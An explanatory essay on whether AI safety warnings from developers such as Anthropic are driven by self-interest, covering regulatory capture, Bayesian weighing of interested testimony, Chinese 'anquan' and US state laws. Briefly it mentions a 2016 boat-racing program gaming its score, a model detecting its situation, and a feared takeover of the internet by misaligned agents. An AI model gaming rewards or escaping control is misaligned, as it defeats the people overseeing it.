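# Whether AI Safety Arguments Are Read as Corporate or National Self-Interest

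## What it means to read a safety argument as self-interest

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that a Chinese state newspaper dismissed the essay as a disguised plan to contain China, and that President Donald Trump answered it by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy". Both replies dealt less with the danger Amodei described than with who might gain from his warning. Warnings about AI have drawn similar replies since at least 2023. The suspicion arises because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek), know more than outsiders about what those models can do and also sell them.

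A safety argument has two parts: a claim that an AI system, or the way people are developing it, is dangerous, and a rule, restriction or act of restraint in response to that danger. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the danger is that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and the remedy is "pacing", which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. People can accept that the danger is real but reject the remedy, and they often suspect the motives behind the remedy alone.

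It also matters whom the remedy would restrict. Pacing would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors, but the same essay supports measures that fall mainly on China. These include export controls, which are government limits on selling goods to foreigners or giving them access. In AI, they cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, and sometimes models. Amodei asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). China's commerce ministry had already described American export controls in May 2025 as an abuse meant "to contain and suppress China", in a statement quoted in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* (Bishop, 2025).

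Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Anthropic's Claude, and that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation as well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An American developer that argues for either measure on safety grounds is also asking its government to slow down its Chinese competitors.

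### Sincere, mixed and pretextual warnings

A motive attribution is a hearer's judgement about why a speaker makes a claim. For a safety argument, there are three main possibilities. The speaker may be sincere, and would give the same warning with nothing to gain. The speaker may have mixed motives, believing the warning and also profiting from it. Or the warning may be a pretext, a stated reason that the speaker would not act on without the hidden benefit.

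All three readings appeared in one dispute in October 2025, which Albergotti (2025) described for the news site Semafor in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated firm shapes public rules to protect itself from competitors, so Sacks was alleging a pretext. Albergotti disagreed, judging after years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, granted that Anthropic's employees are truly worried, and thought this made the company's mission hypocritical, since the company benefits from framing safety as a problem while continuing to build AI.

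The definition of a pretext implies a test, which is to remove the benefit and see whether the speaker still acts on the warning. Outsiders can seldom run this test on a company that sells AI, because the warning and the benefit tend to come together. Anthropic is open about the benefit. Amodei writes that the company set out to show it could "build carefully and succeed commercially", and that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. When a speaker openly professes both aims, showing that he benefits does not prove that the warning is a pretext, since a speaker with mixed motives would be expected to benefit too.

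Some critics therefore leave sincerity aside. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees with him that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he objects that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes its chief executive a poor choice to decide how fast everyone may develop AI. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports reactions to Amodei's essay ranging from calling it a "marketing ploy" before the share sale to complaining that pacing is nowhere near enough. Alberto takes Amodei at his word because he sees weaknesses in the proposal even if it is sincere.

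The line between sincere and mixed motives is also less sharp than the definitions suggest, because self-interest can shape what a person sincerely believes. Someone paid to build a technology carefully has an incentive to believe both that it is dangerous and that careful builders should be the ones to build it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a standard account of the mixed case, drawn from the study of ordinary regulation. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) begins with a puzzle from his own career. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, an American government body, where he reviewed proposed federal rules. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that the industries that would have to pay for the rules did not always oppose them, and that some of their representatives feared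 he would get rid of a few.

The economist Bruce Yandle argued that firms want protection from competition, and that a well-built regulation can supply it while the public sees only a public purpose. He named his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory after American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures sent them customers. Regulators were content as well, since the laws were easy to administer, and none of the three groups had to lie about the harm that alcohol does.

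Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published 16 years later, states explicitly that the Baptists supply a moral case politicians can repeat in public, the bootleggers supply money, and a lasting regulation needs both. It adds that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want fewer competitors and the same number of drinkers. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned clean coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups both celebrated, while miners of cleaner western coal lost the advantage their product should have given them.

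A firm can profit from a rule that restricts it. When courts and agencies protected the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply. The same protections closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to logging, lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million. So if a rule restricts others more, a company's willingness to accept it does not settle the question of motive.

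Writers hostile to AI regulation took up the theory early. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used it to explain calls for AI rules. Reason, a libertarian magazine, applied it to a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an agency that would license AI systems, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory fits imperfectly because Yandle's two groups are different people, whereas critics of Amodei or Altman see both roles in one man. Yandle came closer to that case when he wrote that in climate policy "bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes." American corn growers, for example, were anxious to save a subsidy for ethanol and began to promote its benefits for the climate. Used that way, the climate argument is a pretext. A grower who had worried about the climate all along would have had mixed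 motives, but might have made the same argument.

An outsider can use the theory to look for signs of self-interest in a rule's terms. Yandle lists provisions that suggest bootleggers' influence, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and exemptions for existing producers. The same check applies to a proposed AI licence or chip restriction, whose terms may fit the danger or the position of the company proposing it. The answer helps in judging the proposed rule but doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since the Baptists could be entirely right about drink even if bootleggers profit from the law.

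### Why motive is not truth, and why it still counts

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. An explanation of why somebody holds a belief can be correct without settling whether the belief is true. C. S. Lewis mockingly called a common form of this fallacy "Bulverism", in which a person assumes without argument that an opponent is wrong and then explains why the opponent holds that view.

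People on both sides of the AI dispute question their opponents' motives. In a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and declared the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His question is fair, but neither it nor the magazine's list of his investments in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft is evidence of what AI systems will do. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, separated motive from danger in a statement quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, saying that the public cannot really trust what "these self-interested billionaires say" but that the technology they are building is still dangerous.

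The fallacy applies to arguments that hearers can examine for themselves. If a developer publishes the records of an incident and outsiders can study them, the developer's reasons for publishing hardly matter. But much of a safety argument is testimony. A company reports what its unreleased models did in internal tests, or how fast its research is speeding up, and most hearers cannot check these claims. The company's interest is then a legitimate part of the evidence, as a witness's interest is in court. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, would let a third party check some of this testimony.

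Bayes' rule shows how much a witness's interest should count. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the speaker warns of it". The probability of danger after the warning is

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(D) is the prior, the hearer's probability of danger before anyone speaks. P(W | D) is the chance that this speaker would warn if the danger were real, and P(W | not D) is the chance that they would warn if it were not. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 0.2.

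| Speaker | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Company that profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Speaker who would warn in either case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

If the expert warns of a danger, the probability that it is real is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. If the company gives the warning, the probability is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 0.27. Both are equally likely to warn of a real danger, so the company's warning is weaker evidence only because the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger.

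The last row shows the most suspicious case, in which the speaker would warn whether or not the danger was real. The warning then leaves the hearer's probability at the prior of 0.2. It could lower that probability only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and a profit motive does not normally have that effect. A hearer who learns that the speaker profits from a warning therefore has reason to give it less weight, but not to conclude from the profit alone that it is false.

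The same arithmetic applies to companies that profit when people aren't worried. Suppose a developer that dislikes regulation would dismiss a danger with probability 0.9 if it is unreal and 0.6 if it is real. Its dismissal lowers a listener's probability that the danger is real only from 0.2 to about 0.14. A disinterested expert who would dismiss an unreal danger with the same probability, 0.9, but a real one with probability only 0.1, would lower it to about 0.03.

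Agreement among interested speakers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Alberto notes that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's proposal. Four independent warnings from companies like the one in the table would raise the probability of danger to about 0.56. But these companies sell similar products to the same public and investors, so whatever leads one to warn without cause may well lead the others to do so. The right figure would therefore be between 0.27 and 0.56.

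The formula has no term for sincerity. A sincere pessimist who would sound the alarm in any circumstances belongs in the last row with the cynic. Motive matters to hearers as a clue to how closely a speaker's warnings track the danger, so they look for costly signals, acts that require a sacrifice that a speaker without the professed motive would not make.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

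All of this assumes that the hearer knows which danger the speaker means. This is often unclear in translation between English and Chinese, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It can describe a system that does not fail or a state that its enemies cannot harm, and it appears in the name of China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur within 15 words of one another in official AI policy texts from China, the United States and the European Union, dated 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* is the most connected term, ahead of "artificial intelligence". Its closest associate is "stability", whereas "safety" is most closely associated with "robustness" in the American texts and with "health" in the European ones. However, "stability" leads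 the next Chinese term, "testing", by only a small margin (0.242 against 0.226 on the paper's scale of association), so the texts do not reduce *anquan* to politics. The collection also mixes statutes with strategy papers, so some of the contrast may come from the kinds of document that each government writes.

A pledge by Chinese AI companies shows the ambiguity in practice. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and others signed a commitment to *rengong zhineng anquan*, the usual Chinese term for "AI safety", which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, urged caution, pointing to standards that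 China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 with input from 10 of the 17 signatories. The standards list 31 risks developers must guard against and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability", come first on the list. Yet the project concedes that some of the 31 risks match international standards, so Singer and the project may each be right about part of what the companies signed.

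The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes motives harder for foreigners to read. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a September 2026 essay that AI in hostile hands threatens China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", and that foreign systems can find software vulnerabilities at scale. Both are matters of *anquan*, but an American engineer might read the first as an authoritarian government's concern with its own survival and would call the second a safety problem. Chinese readers probably have a similar difficulty with American arguments. "AI safety" in translation also suggests national security, and an essay that combines the control of AI systems with restrictions on chips will do little to correct that impression.

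This kind of ambiguity is easy to mistake for pretext. A pretext involves a hidden benefit, and a regulator that puts political security first on a public list has hidden nothing. The translation may have misled foreign readers who take the list to be about runaway AI and later feel deceived.

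## The charge that AI companies warn of danger for commercial gain

Critics who say that AI companies warn of danger for money have two gains in mind. One is protection from competitors, which a company gets if a frightened government writes rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. The other is publicity, because a model that could disrupt a country's banks must be very capable. A charge of regulatory capture needs evidence of what the rules would do to competitors, and a charge of advertising needs evidence that frightening people increases sales.

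### The theory of regulatory capture

The capture charge is that safety rules favor established AI companies, which gives those companies a reason to ask for more rules. The rules impose costs that depend little on a company's size, such as the salaries of people who run tests and write reports. Established companies can spread these costs over more revenue, so they gain on smaller rivals when a government adopts the rules.

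The usual source for this idea is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that American oil companies had sought import quotas from the government instead of cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. An industry with political power therefore prefers control over who may enter the market. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Industries also want governments to hold back substitutes, as butter producers would like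 to suppress margarine.

The step about fixed costs owes more to a later economist, Sam Peltzman. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford legally required American trials far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 raised their costs.

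Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, as a critic in the economics publication ProMarket complains. His own evidence also complicates the charge, because it shows that small firms have more influence over a political decision than their market share would give them. When the government distributed the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil consumption, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. So the theory predicts that an industry will try to shape its rules, but not that the biggest firm will always benefit most.

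Two prominent computer scientists made the charge against AI companies in October 2023. Both were defending open-source or open-weight AI, in which developers publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023), he thought licensing AI would crush innovation but favoured "thoughtful regulation". In Stigler's terms, Ng was accusing the companies of trying to suppress a substitute.

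In a post that DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He said that the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were instead "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, which makes them the Baptists in Yandle's theory. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta was giving away the weights of its own models.

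Hassabis told CNBC that his company was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His departure is good evidence that not everyone who warns of the danger is protecting a company, but it doesn't show that the companies' own warnings are free of commercial motives.

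### Sacks against Anthropic

The October 2025 dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic's Jack Clark began with Clark's speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was optimistic about the technology's progress and also "deeply afraid". As evidence, he cited growing signs that Anthropic's latest model could tell what kind of situation it was in. He also described a 2016 boat-racing program whose boat kept crashing and catching fire because this earned more points than finishing the race.

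Sacks replied on 14 October with his charge of regulatory capture. He added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

Clark's speech gives the capture charge some support. He wanted to tell far more people about his worries, and he observed that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things." But he asked for disclosure, which would not require a startup to obtain a licence. He urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor harm to children and publish details about misaligned systems.

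Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) argued in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that harming startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were paying customers of Anthropic. This is convincing for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but much less so for those that train competing models, which are the kind a captured regulator would try to keep out.

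The argument returned in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked another participant for "setting the record straight", but he kept the same conclusion about Amodei, adding that serious people believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

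Amodei replied on 15 August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. Sacks answered that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers faced no such constraint. Kahn thought the comparison worked against Sacks, since most people support licensing drivers. He also noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that big chains probably find easier to follow. His examples show that regulation and competition can coexist, but the effect of regulation on competition in AI depends on the terms of each rule.

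### What the state laws require, and of whom

The clearest test of the capture charge is legislation that Anthropic supported, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", those that train a single general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally, and give employees an anonymous channel for raising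 concerns.

Amodei's August 2026 claim that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below the revenue threshold is overstated. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report with each release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk, and it may not punish whistleblowers or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. These duties are light, and they don't apply to a startup that never trains such a model.

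New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The Act exempts universities engaged in academic research, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and large developers pay fees towards the cost of oversight. The final version dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them fall outside the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. Most of the startups that buy from Anthropic presumably fit that description. Anthropic also helped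 to pass Illinois' SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei describes it as transparency legislation, like the other two.

To see why the revenue threshold matters, suppose the heavier duties cost any company $5 million a year, a purely illustrative figure.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Do SB 53's heavier duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | No |
| $501 million | about 1% | Yes |
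| $50 billion | 0.01% | Yes |

Without a threshold, the smallest company would pay a share of its revenue 1,000 times as large as the biggest company's share, as the capture theory predicts. The threshold removes that burden from the smallest company, but a challenger that has just passed $500 million still pays 100 times the share that the biggest company pays. So the laws could give the largest developers a small advantage over mid-sized ones, but they hardly affect the startups that Sacks said he was defending.

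His argument about the number of laws is stronger. Each state can add its own forms and deadlines, and the deadlines already differ between California (15 days) and New York (72 hours). Fifty such laws could be a real burden for a small frontier developer. Anthropic says it wants a single federal standard for much the same reason, and that it turned to the states because Congress was slow. But it also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, saying the ban offered no federal alternative.

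The history of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies counts against the claim that Anthropic used the bill to raise costs for startups. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the final bill raised it to $500 million. Amodei says that Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it.

The premise that incumbents back the rules is also weak. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, recounts that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in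 2024. Only a year before, LeCun had accused the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of seeking regulatory capture. The companies' opposition doesn't refute him, because a company may want a federal licence and still fight a state bill that suits it less. But he predicted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would seek burdensome rules, and OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic was, by Amodei's account, "ambivalent" about it.

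Even so, supporting SB 53 required little of Anthropic. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly requires Anthropic to continue. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold and far less for Anthropic, whose sales were running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026. Any advantage Anthropic gained was over large developers that published less than it did. Anthropic could therefore easily have supported SB 53 either out of sincere concern about danger or to gain a good reputation at little cost.

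### Mandatory testing and open-weight models

Anthropic has since asked for much more than disclosure, which gives the charge of regulatory capture more force. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should regulate AI models as they regulate aircraft. An approved third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, replied that a larger regulatory regime would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

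The open-weight developers whom Ng and LeCun defended would feel three effects. The first is cost. Amodei's outline sets its threshold in computing power and does not mention revenue, so if testing cost $5 million, a company with $50 million in revenue could again face a bill of 10 per cent of that revenue. Developers who give their models away may find it especially hard to recover the money.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator would have one chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model, so it might well demand stronger proof of safety before release. Amodei also wants developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards that protect the models' weights. He does not explain how a developer that intends to publish its weights would comply, and a strict regulator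 could read the requirement as a ban on publishing them.

Equal testing passes Yandle's check of a rule's terms. It fits the danger, since a model that can help attack a power grid is just as dangerous if it is free. The difficulty of recalling weights is also a fact about the technology rather than something Anthropic invented. But a security rule that prevented publication regardless of test results would go beyond what the danger requires, and would remove a substitute for Anthropic's product.

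Amodei has tried to answer the objection. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed exempting less capable models built by startups and universities. In his August post he said he wanted tougher tests for the most advanced models than for those behind them, and rules that leave room for open weights. Those exemptions would protect a developer only while it stayed behind. Stigler would worry about a startup that was about to catch up, because it would face the full tests just as it began to threaten the leaders.

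It also matters who runs the tests. Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported Hassabis's claim that the leaders of the other major AI companies agreed with the general direction, and Amodei has endorsed the idea. An industry body can draw on technical knowledge that governments lack, but it could also let incumbents help decide what a newcomer must prove. If Anthropic wanted to answer the charge of regulatory capture, requiring the body to be independent of existing developers would be more useful than another exemption for companies too small to compete with Anthropic.

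### Does fear sell AI?

The second version of the charge is that companies describe their products as dangerous because customers and investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Companies would benefit from this even if no new law were passed.

The Obsolete Newsletter tested this charge in late 2024 by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about human extinction. If warning of extinction were good for business, most of them should have been doing it, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of such a company who explicitly did. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in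 two years without relying on such warnings.

This shows that an AI business can thrive without stoking fear, but a chipmaker and a frontier developer sell different things. Nvidia profits whichever model wins, whereas a young company with an unfamiliar model has to persuade people that it is exceptional. One reader of the newsletter made a similar objection about Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and by November 2023 thought humanity would not go extinct. A cynic who used fear to attract money and then dropped it would have behaved this way. The newsletter's author agreed this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

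In August 2026 Baker, an investor who follows the AI industry closely, blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI, which has fed opposition to data centres. He worried that this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies. He evidently doesn't regard fear as good advertising for AI in general, which makes it harder to argue that fear sells. Sacks, on the same podcast, criticised Amodei for gaining from fear. They could both be right if Anthropic gains while other companies lose.

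Amodei denied that he was to blame. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that people distrust companies and governments in general, and that a cheerful advertisement about curing cancer would strike them as deceptive. He also thought honesty about the risks might do more for a company's credibility than ignoring them. That amounts to admitting a possible commercial benefit, but the benefit he describes comes from candour and would disappear if people caught the company exaggerating.

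Ma also noticed that Amodei and Altman had softened their messages as their companies prepared to list their shares. Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but more recently called it a multiplier of output. If fear of unemployment attracted investors, the companies would have had reason to keep spreading it before listing. The timing may still make people suspicious, because it suggests that commercial circumstances may influence what AI companies say about danger, even if they sometimes push towards reassurance.

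The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a harder case, because the same ability made the model both dangerous and commercially valuable. Amodei wrote afterwards that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and revealed risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now tools of strategic importance. These claims could give a legislator a reason to regulate Anthropic and a bank's head of security a reason to buy from it.

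Outsiders can check a claim about hacking, unlike a forecast of extinction. They can confirm whether a software flaw exists, and evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, can set a model to attack a simulated network and count how often it succeeds. Until an outsider has tested a particular claim, it rests on the company's word. Success in a simulated attack would support the claim about ability, but it would not establish that the model had scrambled global cybersecurity, because real networks have defenders who notice intruders and repair flaws. It also would not show why Anthropic made the announcement, since an accurate warning can also be an effective advertisement.

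The reaction in Washington offers some indirect evidence on this charge. According to Axios, the Trump administration favoured a laissez-faire approach to AI until the "Mythos scare". Officials who disliked regulation had little reason to exaggerate the danger, so their change of course suggests that they found it credible, although they may have relied partly on Anthropic's own account. A company that talks up its models' dangers for publicity could also lose customers to government restrictions like those the administration temporarily placed on foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, in June 2026.

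### The interests of those who dismiss the danger

People who play down the danger have commercial interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) described how the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks. Hoffman's firm held a stake in Anthropic at the time. Anyone who knew the two men's investments could have predicted which side each would take, so their positions add little independent evidence about AI.

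There is also direct evidence of a commercial motive for dismissing the danger. The Obsolete Newsletter cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to stop warning about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI. Two years later, Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He may have believed that, but on Metz's account he also had a business reason for wanting others to believe it, which is the kind of mixed motive that critics attribute to Amodei.

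Opposing a law can be as self-interested as supporting one. Google, OpenAI and Meta would have had to comply with SB 1047, so their objections to it deserve as much skepticism as Anthropic's praise for SB 53. Amodei says that in early 2026 most of the industry still wanted Congress to override all state AI laws, with no apparent federal rules to replace them. If Congress had done so, AI companies would have saved the whole cost of complying with those laws, a more certain gain than any advantage a rule might give them over competitors.

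Both camps spend money on the argument, and each cites the other's spending against it. Clark said in the speech that provoked Sacks that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He named nobody and gave no figure. His remark also attributed a motive to his opponents, and he soon called it perplexing when Sacks attributed one to him. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on testing and job losses, which Amodei presented as a sign of seriousness. The promise shows that Anthropic wants the rules enough to spend money on them, but a company would do that whether it feared its own technology or expected the rules to hold back its competitors.

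## What developers' conduct shows about their motives

A company sacrifices little by issuing a warning, so people who doubt its motives look at what it is willing to give up. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in the 1970s to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if their degrees taught them nothing useful. A degree is evidence of ability if less able people find it too hard to earn.

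The same reasoning applies to an AI company considering a safety measure. Let c be the measure's cost, b its commercial benefit (such as goodwill or protection from lawsuits), and v the value that the company places on safety for its own sake. An opportunist, whose v is zero, adopts the measure only if b is greater than c. A company that cares about safety adopts it if b + v is greater than c. The measure therefore distinguishes between them only when

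b < c < b + v

If refusing a contract cost a company $200 million but earned it $150 million worth of goodwill, an opportunist would sign, while a company that valued its principles at more than $50 million would refuse. If the goodwill were worth $250 million, both would refuse, and observers couldn't infer a company's motive from its refusal.

This suggests three questions to ask about any act. What did it cost? Can outsiders verify it? Would an opportunist have done it too?

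### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Negotiations over the military's use of its Claude models later broke down, as Thubron recounts in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense contractors must now certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in military work.

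The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

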